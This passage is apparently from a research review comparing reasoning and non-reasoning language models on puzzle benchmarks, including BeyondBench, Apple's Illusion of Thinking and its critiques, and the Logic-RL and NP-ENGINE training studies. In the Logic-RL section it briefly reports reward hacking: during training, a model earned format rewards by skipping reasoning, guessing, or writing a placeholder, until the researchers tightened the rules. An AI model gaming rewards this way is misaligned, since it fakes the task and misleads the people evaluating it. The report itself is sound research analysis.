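| Modular systems | 83.2% | 89.2% | 3,655 | 3,586 | 100% | 100% |
| N-queens | 43.8% | 44.3% | 5,386 | 7,317 | 90% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 34.7% | 34.3% | 139 | 6,003 | 100% | 66% |
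| Matrix-chain multiplication | 29.3% | 28.4% | 3,543 | 4,994 | 95% | 95% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 48.5% | 38.5% | 1,041 | 6,163 | 100% | 75% |
| Logic grids | 63.0% | 50.0% | 4,082 | 4,542 | 98% | 98% |
| Constraint optimisation | 72.6% | 21.0% | 4,997 | 6,169 | 100% | 100% |

(Cryptarithmetic puzzles replace the digits of a sum with letters. Modular systems ask for a number that leaves given remainders. N-queens asks for queens on a board that do not attack one another, and constraint optimisation asks for the most profitable set of projects within fixed resources.)

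Constraint optimisation alone reverses the result. On the other eight tasks in the table, the thinking model is ahead by an average of about two points. Its clearest win is in satisfiability, where it scored more than twice as high as the instruct model even though nearly half its answers were unreadable. The instruct model wrote 56 tokens there, barely enough to list the values it chose. Theory predicts this pattern when one model reasons and the other answers immediately.

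### Unreadable answers and a probable output cap

Over the whole hard suite, 98% of the instruct model's answers and 85% of the thinking model's were readable. Dividing each model's score by its share of readable answers would put the thinking model ahead, 49% to 47%. These adjusted scores are too high, because a model is more likely to leave a hard puzzle unfinished than an easy one, so the missing answers would have been wrong more often than the readable ones.

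The compliance figures are also unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, solved 55.3% of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles while following the format in only 17.5% of its answers, so the program that read the answers must have accepted many that broke the format. On the medium suite, nearly every model, from a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to GPT-5, has a compliance rate of exactly 92.00%. Models that different would not all fail on the same share of questions by chance, so the figure probably reflects something about the questions or the program.

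An output cap may explain most of the unreadable answers. Srivastava and colleagues give the limit as 32,768 tokens in their appendix and as each model's own maximum in the main text, but the token counts suggest a much lower limit on the hard suite. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gave a readable answer to only 1.5% of the N-queens puzzles and averaged 7,369 tokens. Its average would have been close to 32,768 if it had been hitting that limit. No full-precision open-weight model averaged more than 7,800 tokens on any hard task, though several averaged more than 10,000 on the medium suite, which is meant to be easier. A limit of about 8,192 tokens on the hard suite would explain all of this.

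Such a limit could also explain the results on constraint optimisation, where every answer from the thinking model was supposedly readable. The required answer is a list of project numbers in square brackets. A model comparing possible selections may write many such lists, and a lenient grading program could take one from an unfinished answer and mark it wrong. The standard Qwen3 models have the same combination of perfect format compliance, around 6,000 tokens and low scores. GPT-4o scored 36% with 688 tokens, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 96% with 1,930, so long reasoning doesn't prevent a model from solving these problems if it finishes. The instruct model might also just be better at this task, and only the transcripts could show which explanation is right.

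The logic-grid scores, which average results on two puzzle sizes, have a similar problem. The thinking model's mean of 50% with a standard deviation of 50 points implies that it solved every puzzle of one size and none of the other. The instruct model's figures imply that it solved 100% of one size and 26% of the other. A test with one trivial size and one that a model never solves is a poor measure of how well the model reasons.

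Microsoft's Phi-4 models show the same trade-off more clearly. On the hard suite, the chat model scored 28.2%, Phi-4-reasoning 36.2%, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had further reinforcement learning, 28.2%. The drop does not necessarily mean that reinforcement learning undid the gain, because the share of readable answers also fell, from 97% to 76% and then 71%, as average length rose from 1,033 tokens to 6,688 and then 7,003.

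| Task | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular systems | 10.4% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Boolean satisfiability | 25.9% | 55.0% | 47.6% |
| N-queens | 25.0% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| N-queens answers in a readable format | 89.5% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

Both reasoning models gained more than 40 points on modular systems, where roughly 80% of their answers were readable. On N-queens they produced almost no answers that could be scored. Averaging the two results measures how well the models reason within a fairly tight token limit, which may matter to someone paying for tokens, but it doesn't measure whether the training helped.

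### Two sets of scores

The summary scores for proprietary models are also inconsistent with their scores on individual tasks. The BeyondBench leaderboard gives o3-mini 57.9% on the hard suite and GPT-4o 29.1%, a gap of about 29 points. But the models' scores on the ten hard tasks, which the same paper lists separately, average 80.8% and 37.4%, a gap of about 43 points. Weighting the tasks by their number of variations raises o3-mini's average to 83%, so weighting does not explain the discrepancy. For the chat model Phi-4, the summary score and the task average are both 28.2%, so the discrepancy is not just a difference in method. The summary score makes at least one reasoning model look much weaker than its task scores do.

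The task scores for proprietary models are imprecise. All their logic-grid scores are multiples of five, which suggests that each model was tested on 20 puzzles, although Srivastava and colleagues report using 100 per task. With 20 puzzles, a score of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points.

GPT-5 scored 71.7% on the hard suite with tools, including the ability to run code, and 50.3% without them. The higher score combines reasoning with tool use, so it doesn't measure how well the model searches in text. A model can solve a Sudoku, for example, by writing a short search program. The paper also labels GPT-5 "non-reasoning" in a statistical comparison with o3, although according to the leaderboard notes it ran with maximum reasoning effort.

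An experiment that varied the reasoning budget should have avoided most of these problems, since it tested each model with both a little reasoning and a lot. With the larger budget, GPT-5-nano gained 42 points on the hard suite and o3 gained about four. But o3 reasons even at its lowest setting, so its small gain is weak evidence about the value of reasoning. Tool use may have inflated GPT-5-nano's gain. Srivastava and colleagues report that a larger budget raised its easy-suite score from 52% to 96%, and separately that tools raised it from 58% to 96%. If both experiments ended with the same tool-assisted run, Srivastava and colleagues attributed much of the same improvement to both the larger budget and the tools.

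### A larger gap in the same data

If the standard Qwen3 models were thinking, BeyondBench contains another comparison that its main conclusions overlook. Qwen2.5, the previous generation, consists of ordinary chat models in similar sizes. These are their hard-suite scores:

| Qwen2.5 size | Score | Qwen3 size | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 0.6 billion | 14.5% | 13.3 |
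| 1.5 billion | 3.2% | 1.7 billion | 24.4% | 21.2 |
| 3 billion | 8.1% | 4 billion | 34.3% | 26.2 |
| 7 billion | 16.4% | 8 billion | 36.8% | 20.4 |
| 14 billion | 22.6% | 14 billion | 42.5% | 19.9 |
| 32 billion | 26.3% | 32 billion | 43.4% | 17.1 |

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored slightly higher than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's 33.4%. Qwen3 is newer and had different pretraining, so reasoning cannot explain the whole difference. Still, a gap of 13 to 26 points is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning adds almost nothing.

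Srivastava and colleagues conclude from results like these that larger models bring diminishing returns. Across all three suites, Qwen3's score rose by 6.5 points between 8 and 14 billion parameters and by 1.8 between 14 and 32 billion. Some of that flattening comes from the easy suite, where the models were already scoring above 80%. On the hard suite, a low output cap would hold back large reasoning models in particular, since the ability to solve a puzzle doesn't help a model that reaches the cap before it finishes. The narrowing gap above 4 billion parameters may therefore be partly a result of the test.

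Supposedly similar models also differ in their mathematical training. On the hard suite, the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.0%, compared with 16.4% for the general model. At 72 billion parameters, the mathematics version scored 12.6%, compared with 33.4% for the general model, though only 78% of the mathematics version's answers were readable. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model started from this mathematics line, so comparing it with the general chat model could understate how much distillation improved its puzzle solving.

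### How the models fail

Srivastava and colleagues also examined 500 failed answers from each kind of model. The ordinary models usually made an error early and did not detect it. The reasoning models got further and often tried to correct themselves, but 87.6% of those corrections introduced new errors. This figure overstates how often checking does harm, because the sample excluded any answers that a correction had rescued. It therefore does not rule out the idea that checking explains much of the gap between the two kinds of model.

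The paper's main example is a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. According to the paper, the standard Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves and then tried to put a large disk on a smaller one. The thinking version made 89 correct moves, stopped to consider whether its method was optimal, explored three alternatives, and lost track of where the disks were. These details cannot be right, though the story about long reasoning is plausible. In the shortest solution, disk 5 first moves at move 16, but the paper shows it still on its starting peg after 22 correct moves. Move 90 should be of disk 2, but in the paper's transcript the thinking model moves disk 4, and this is not marked as a mistake. The example therefore cannot establish where either model failed.

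They also report that accuracy on some tasks collapses as puzzles get larger. Most open-weight models did well on Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more, and accuracy on Sudoku fell from 80–90% on four-by-four grids to under 10% on nine-by-nine ones. A limit on reasoning could cause such a steep drop, but so could compounding errors or an output cap. Researchers have argued over the same question in tests that compare matched pairs of models on Hanoi puzzles of increasing size.

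Other tasks got no harder as the puzzles got larger, so puzzle size is a poor measure of difficulty even within one benchmark. GPT-OSS solved 78.0% of cryptarithmetic puzzles with short words and 90.4% with longer ones. Longer words can add constraints as well as letters, and more constraints leave fewer possibilities to search.

### Puzzles that are hard for solvers

The effort an automated solver needs may be a better measure, but it tends to rise with the size of the grid and the number of clues. On ZebraLogic, Lin and colleagues found that o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens for each contradiction that the solver Z3 ran into, up to about 20 contradictions. Beyond 30, the amount of reasoning levelled off. The model and the solver may have been doing similar work, or the model may just have been writing more about longer puzzles.

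Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tried to separate the two using satisfiability formulas, which consist of clauses that must all be true at once. Many researchers judge the difficulty of random formulas by the number of clauses per variable, which a model could read off without search. Verma instead built two families of formulas with nearly the same number of clauses per variable. Each formula describes a network in which every point has a rule requiring an odd or even number of its links to be switched on, and the rules cannot all be satisfied. In one family, the network is a ladder, and the contradiction has a short proof. In the other, the network is an expander, whose points are so well connected that any proof of the standard kind must be exponentially long. At about 60 variables, a standard solver hit a median of 117 conflicts on the ladders and 5,550 on the expanders.

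Three instruction-tuned models then judged 243 formulas each, answering only whether each one could be satisfied. Answers without a readable verdict counted as wrong.

| Formula family | Can be satisfied? | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, few clauses | Yes | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Ladder (easy for the solver) | No | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander (hard for the solver) | No | 18% | 53% | 30% |
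| Random, many clauses (easiest for the solver) | No | 27% | 0% | 2% |

Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on the ladders than on the expanders, and Mistral Large 3 did 17 points better, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. When the three models' results were pooled, the difference was 1.7 points, well within the range expected by chance. The random formulas with many clauses were the easiest for the solver, but all three models did badly on them.

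The models' scores also depended on details that do not affect the logic. Llama 3.3 was correct every time on a set of pigeonhole formulas, which describe fitting n + 1 pigeons into n holes, when they were written in their usual form. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the order, its accuracy fell to 6.7%. The model had probably recognised a familiar formula, or at least relied on how the formula was written. Llama 4 showed no such drop because it already got nearly all of the formulas wrong in their usual form.

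These results are a good reason not to use solver effort to predict which puzzle types will be hardest for chat models. They are weaker evidence about reasoning models. Random guessing would get half of these questions right, and the chat models mostly did worse than that on the unsatisfiable formulas. Llama 4 seems to have answered "satisfiable" to every random formula. There is no reason to expect puzzles that require a longer search to be harder for a model that does not search.

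Verma tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, but left it out of the main analysis because 189 of its 243 answers contained no readable verdict. A follow-up measured how many tokens a reasoning model used rather than how often it was right. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, the model used more on the ladders than on the expanders, whereas the solver needed more effort on the expanders. With a cap of about 32,000, the model's difference disappeared. On the random formulas with many clauses, which take a solver almost no effort, all 28 answers that gave a verdict at the lower cap had used the entire token budget. A fair comparison of reasoning and instruction-tuned models therefore has to make one kind of puzzle gradually larger, give both models enough tokens to finish, and check how many answers were finished.

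## Matched pairs tested as a puzzle grows

In June 2025, Apple researchers published the best-known comparison of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They made four puzzles steadily larger until both reasoning and non-reasoning models stopped solving them. They concluded that reasoning models still lack general problem-solving ability, a claim that has held up less well than their measurements. Critics soon replied that the tests were at fault, and the researchers revised the paper, dropping some of the largest puzzles.

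### Four puzzles and two pairs

The puzzles included Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In Checker Jumping, n red checkers and n blue checkers start on opposite sides of one empty space and must change places by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, moving only the top block of a stack.

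The first matched pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, using the same weights both times. The second was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and answered 25 times at each puzzle size. A simulator played through the moves, and an answer counted only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. The solution did not have to be the shortest.

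| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^n − 1 moves | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | about 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 moves for three pairs | about 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | grows roughly in line with n | about 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking ones or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better. On the largest, both scored zero, although the thinking models' scores reached zero at a slightly larger puzzle size. Compounding errors alone can produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence of a special limit on reasoning.

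They also compared the pairs using equal numbers of tokens. The non-thinking model could use as many tokens as the thinking one on repeated short attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. The thinking models still led at medium difficulty, on average over the four puzzles, so extra tokens don't explain the whole lead. Using the tokens in one long chain, where later steps can build on earlier ones, also seems to matter.

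The thinking models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were well below their token limit. The drop was sharpest in OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no non-thinking counterpart in the study, and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning models cannot make use of extra tokens on harder problems.

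### The output cap

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that a full Tower of Hanoi solution may not fit under the output cap. (Claude Opus wrote most of this comment.) At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for n disks takes 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of a 64,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
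| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The 64,000-token cap made any puzzle with more than 12 disks impossible, and the revised paper leaves those out. But the cap cannot explain failures at 8 disks. Even though the prompt told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they tried out a solution in their reasoning, the 8-disk list would fit within the cap 25 times.

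Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks, on the assumption that models write out the whole list again after every move. Readers pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that collapse comes well before the cap and argues instead that the models choose to stop, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This must account for some failures, but it does not fit well with where the errors occurred. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list. Separate counts of illegal moves and unfinished lists would show how often each happened.

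Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the objection more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached, so no single answer had to contain the whole solution. Over ten trials at each size, success still dropped off at around 8 disks. The number of tokens per request also fell at that size, which suggests that reluctance to write a long list does not fully explain the shorter reasoning.

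### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen correctly objects that six or more pairs in River Crossing cannot get across with a boat for three, and that the original paper counted models as failing when they did not solve these puzzles. The revised version stops at five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this changes little, because the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

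That reply is fair for the models they tested but does not apply to reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable crossings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across the river. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

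A boat that holds four makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and repeating this brings 100 pairs over in 197 trips without separating an actor from their agent. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, the solver has to split pairs up and search for a safe order of crossings. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a graph of accuracy against it can be misleading.

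The Blocks World instructions caused a smaller problem because they required the fewest possible moves, while the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen points out that finding the minimum is NP-hard, whereas finding a nearly shortest solution takes only linear time. A model that followed the instructions may have used much of its reasoning on a requirement that the simulator did not check.

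### One wrong move

A single bad move among the 255 needed for 8 disks failed the whole answer, so a small, steady error rate could look like a sudden collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and none at 9 disks, and a constant error rate is enough to explain that drop. An error rate of about 0.67% per move would give 18.2% at 8 disks and only 3.3% at 9. A model with a true success rate of 3.3% would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. Exactly 25 answers cannot give 18.2%, so fewer probably remained after Shojaee and colleagues filtered out those in the wrong format, which would make a score of zero even more likely.

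*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reached a similar view with a modified puzzle. Models had to give the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle whose disks were randomly labelled, so that they could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

Shojaee and colleagues doubt that random sampling is to blame, because R1 also collapsed with the temperature at zero, where it always picks the most likely token. But this setting removes only the randomness, so the model still writes a wrong token if that token is the most likely one. R1 did worse at temperature zero, failing at 8 disks and, in Blocks World, at 4 blocks instead of 30.

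*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that all the errors are random. The study gave models the rule for solving a puzzle and one position at a time, and measured how often they got each move wrong. In Tower of Hanoi, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini stayed at or below 8% on every move, up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most moves had error rates near zero, but on large boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Different models failed on largely different moves. Asking a model the same question many times and taking a vote removes random slips, but does not help with a move the model usually gets wrong. A steady error rate therefore describes Tower of Hanoi reasonably well but Checker Jumping poorly.

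### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models a solution method in the prompt for these two puzzles. The models still failed at about the same sizes, so the researchers inferred that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps.

When Lawsen asked several of the models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and a model can write a textbook program from memory, so this is not much of a test of reasoning. But it suggests that the models had already learned the method and failed to carry it out for hundreds of moves in a row.

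The pseudocode supplied for Checker Jumping is only an instruction to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends, which leaves all of the search to the model. A model's failure on this puzzle is therefore no evidence that it cannot carry out a known procedure.

Pushkin and Abbé ran a fairer version of the test, in which the prompt gave the best strategy for each puzzle. Models that wrote the whole solution in one answer generally did worse than models that made each move in a separate request. This supports a narrower form of the Apple finding, that these models become unreliable when they have to apply even a good method many times within one answer.

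### Playing one move at a time

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with up to 8 disks in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3.1, which is newer than the V3 used in the Apple study. The thinking models did consistently better, but all the models collapsed as the number of disks rose. No answer reached the 30,000-token cap. These results support the reported advantage of thinking models at medium sizes and the eventual collapse of both kinds of model, but not the claim that ordinary models can do better on easy puzzles. However, Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

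They then gave the non-thinking models a board to play on. At each turn, the model received the current position and its own past moves, so it no longer had to keep track of the disks. It moved a disk through a tool that blocked illegal moves. Accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than before, though it should have risen if losing track were the main problem.

The models got stuck in loops, returning to positions they had already visited. At 8 disks they repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time. A model tends to choose the same move when it sees the same position, and the board doesn't show that the move has already failed to make progress. The list of past moves does, but the models made little use of it. Because the tool blocked illegal moves, a bad choice also didn't end the game, so the loop could continue. A model that writes out a whole solution can instead rely on the regular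 pattern of the moves or on solutions it saw in training.

Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random player. As the number of disks rose, the models' choices became less like either player's, as one would expect if the models were repeating the same wrong pattern.

The experiment does not measure the gap between thinking and non-thinking models, because only non-thinking models played on the board. But reasoning does not seem to prevent looping. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns on one puzzle, the pair began to struggle at just 4 disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

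Playing one move at a time did help in Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, which is puzzling, but their setup differed in two ways that probably matter. The prompt included a strategy for choosing a direction from the current position. It also left out the earlier moves. Sinha and colleagues found, by planting errors in a running sum, that a record of past mistakes can make new ones more likely. No experiment has yet separated these two effects on the same puzzle and models.

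### Nine puzzles, and chains of 128 steps

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the Apple design to nine puzzles: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, satisfiability, cryptarithmetic, graph colouring, water jugs, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They tested six models, using thinking mode where available, and checked every answer with a program. Accuracy fell most steeply between the third and fourth difficulty levels. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's attempts ended without a complete, readable answer.

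These results are rougher than the precise rules suggest. The study records only a pass or a failure for each model at each level, so an individual model's result can only change abruptly. It uses "collapse" both for a steep fall in accuracy and for an unfinished or unreadable answer, which mixes reasoning errors with running out of tokens. Nearly every model failed even the easiest Sudoku, and GPT-5 Pro, which passed satisfiability up to the sixth level, got no further than the first level of Sudoku. Miscounting may be part of the reason, since the answer had to be a string of 81 digits. The Checker Jumping program also accepts a jump over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid. The study tested no non-thinking counterparts, so it doesn't show how much reasoning helps.

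*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) compared seven instruction-tuned models with nine reasoning models, all with downloadable weights. Each prompt gave a chain of rules with meaningless names (if A then B, if B then C) and the premise that the first item holds. The model had to judge whether the last item holds by answering "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The chains had up to 128 steps. In another test, the chain had five steps and a further premise contradicted one of the middle steps, and "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

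Two pairs of related models show the range of results:

| Model | 128-step chain | Chain with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning | 100% | 7.5% |

The test cannot really show, as Islam and colleagues conclude, that long chains are not what makes these models fail, because the right answer to every chain question was "True". A model that always answered "True" would score 100% on chains of any length and 0% on contradictions, and all seven instruction-tuned models scored almost exactly that. The instruction-tuned models also had only 128 tokens per answer, too few to write out a 128-step chain, while the reasoning models had between 6,144 and 8,192. A study by He and colleagues found that models answering without written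 reasoning could barely combine four rearrangements of five objects. The instruction-tuned models are therefore much more likely to have defaulted to "True" than to have made 128 deductions without writing them out.

The contradiction test is more informative. The distilled Llama model nearly always answered "True" on short chains without a contradiction and answered "Indeterminate" 72.5% of the time when there was one, so it was reacting to the contradiction. This model had no reinforcement learning of its own, so its advantage came from distillation. The gap between the two Gemma models is much smaller. The prompt had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "True" is a defensible answer. Some of the gap may come from how the models understood the question.

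### Later models at the same sizes

The puzzle sizes at which models collapsed in 2025 do not look like fixed limits. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size without a planning program, although earlier researchers had reported failure above 6 disks. The figure is approximate because the researchers also used GPT-5-mini to judge written plans. In the nine-puzzle study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke down earlier overall than GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. But newer models had trouble too, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi.

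A newer model does not always do better, and how it is run may matter more than its age. On four planning tasks, including a disguised version of Blocks World, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 98%, GPT-5-mini 77% and GPT-5.4 only 28%. GPT-5.4 is newer and larger than GPT-5-mini, so its low score may be because it answered with little or no reasoning.

With outside help, models can solve much larger puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 look several moves ahead at difficult points and vote among its own predictions. With the strategy in the prompt, it solved 80% of Checker Jumping puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. The models in the Apple study had failed at 24 moves, though they had to solve the puzzle in a single answer and weren't given the strategy. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models lost accuracy on deep logic circuits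 when they worked in text alone, but letting them write and run code prevented much of the loss.

None of these studies includes a flagship model from the second half of 2026. Given what GPT-5-mini could do, such a model could probably solve puzzles with more than 8 or 9 disks in a single answer, but its accuracy would likely still fall at some larger size.

### What the pairs hold fixed

Making one puzzle larger keeps its rules, wording and answer format the same, so these cannot explain why the gap between the models changes with size. This is clearly better than comparing scores across a mixed benchmark, but size can still change more than one thing. Extra disks in the Tower of Hanoi mainly make the answer longer, while extra pairs in River Crossing can make the search harder, or hardly matter if the boat is also bigger.

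Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two modes belong to one model, the gap between them measures only what long reasoning adds. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and V3 also includes the effects of differences in their training. The comparison at equal token use shows that R1's lead does not come only from generating more tokens. It does not show whether V3 could have used a long chain of reasoning equally well after some training on worked examples alone. Researchers would have to train models themselves to find that out.

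## Training experiments on puzzles

In 2025, several teams trained models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on puzzles and reported large gains between tests before and after training. A score can rise because the model has learned the required answer format, writes more before answering, or searches better. The studies differ in how well they distinguish these causes.

### Training on knights and knaves

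Xie and colleagues began Logic-RL with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. In one example puzzle, Zoey claims that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver claims that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave making a true claim, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. Puzzles with more characters require checking more cases in this way.

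A program generated fewer than 5,000 training puzzles, each with 3 to 7 characters and a single solution. A checker gave every sampled response two scores. The format score was +1 if the reasoning and the answer were inside the right tags and −1 otherwise. The answer score was +2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one that was missing or unreadable. The first format rules were too loose, and the model earned the reward without reasoning by skipping straight to the answer, guessing repeatedly, or writing "thinking process here" in place of reasoning. Xie and colleagues closed these loopholes one at a time, for example by requiring each tag to appear exactly once and in order.

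Training ran for 3,600 steps. Over the first 1,000, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000.

| Characters | Before training | After training | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (not in training) | 49% | 99% | 68% | 91% |
| 3 | 40% | 99% | 57% | 73% |
| 4 | 25% | 94% | 49% | 77% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% | 32% | 78% |
| 6 | 6% | 91% | 23% | 75% |
| 7 | 2% | 80% | 21% | 88% |
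| 8 (not in training) | 1% | 67% | 11% | 83% |
| Average | 19% | 89% | 37% | 81% |

The rise in accuracy from 1% to 67% on 8-character puzzles shows that the model learned a method that works beyond the training sizes. But the method is less reliable on larger puzzles, because if the model made errors at a constant rate per character, 91% accuracy with six characters would imply about 88% with eight. The work may grow faster than the number of characters, or some long answers may have been cut off, since the limit in training was 4,096 tokens.

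The mix of sizes probably helped training get started. With eight attempts per puzzle, the untrained model would solve up to 98% of the 3-character puzzles but no more than 15% of the 7-character ones.

Xie and colleagues also trained the ordinary base model in the same way. Its accuracy and reward rose along almost the same curves as the instruction-tuned model's, though its answers grew longer more quickly and its final accuracy was slightly lower. Earlier instruction tuning therefore made little difference on these puzzles, and RLVR could turn either model into a strong solver.

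To compare RLVR with SFT, the researchers sampled answers from the starting model, kept the shortest correct ones and fine-tuned on those. This raised accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. They also measured memorisation by changing one character's statement or reordering the statements in training puzzles. The memorisation score is the accuracy on the original puzzles multiplied by the share of solved puzzles that the model gets wrong once they are altered. A model that solves 80% of its training puzzles and fails a quarter of those after the change scores 0.2. This score rose quickly under SFT but hardly at all under RLVR.

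The comparison unfairly favours RLVR because the SFT model had no long reasoning to imitate. It was trained on a weak model's shortest correct answers, which contain little checking or backtracking. A fairer test would be to fine-tune on a strong reasoning model's solutions to the same puzzles.

Training on puzzles alone also raised scores on two mathematics competitions, by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9%, for example, would be a 125% gain.

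### Problems with better and worse answers

In *NP-ENGINE*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ten problems where, unlike in knights-and-knaves puzzles, a valid answer can still be a poor one. The problems include graph colouring, meeting scheduling, packing a knapsack and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. Each problem type has a generator that makes new instances, a checker that tests whether an answer obeys the constraints, and a heuristic solver that finds a good solution for comparison. For the travelling salesman problem, the solver builds tours from several starting cities by always going to the nearest unvisited city, then makes small improvements until none are left or time runs out.

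An answer gets +1 or −1 for its format. If it breaks a constraint, it also gets −1.5. If it is feasible (obeys every constraint), it instead gets a quality score of up to 1 on top of the format score. For a tour, the quality score is the length of the solver's tour divided by that of the model's, so a tour twice as long as the solver's scores 0.5.

Li and colleagues applied GRPO to the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M model, using about 5,000 examples and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. They had found that the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often stopped following instructions under this training. The test problems were larger than the training problems. For example, in set cover, which asks for the fewest subsets that together include every element, the training problems had up to 30 elements and the test problems had 30 to 40.

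The share of feasible answers rose from 29.6% to 93.1%, compared with 62.1% for GPT-4o. The average quality score rose from 14.6 to 46.6, compared with GPT-4o's 36.2. However, that average counts an infeasible answer as zero, so it rises whenever more answers become feasible, even if they are no better. Dividing it by the share of feasible answers gives a rough measure of how good the feasible ones are:

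| Problems | Feasible, before | Feasible, after | Feasible, GPT-4o | Quality if feasible, before | Quality if feasible, after | Quality if feasible, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph structure | 11.0% | 89.7% | 64.7% | 28% | 31% | 45% |
| Scheduling | 40.0% | 85.0% | 79.0% | 50% | 51% | 76% |
| Splitting a graph | 67.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Choosing a subset | 26.7% | 93.7% | 14.7% | 57% | 84% | 63% |
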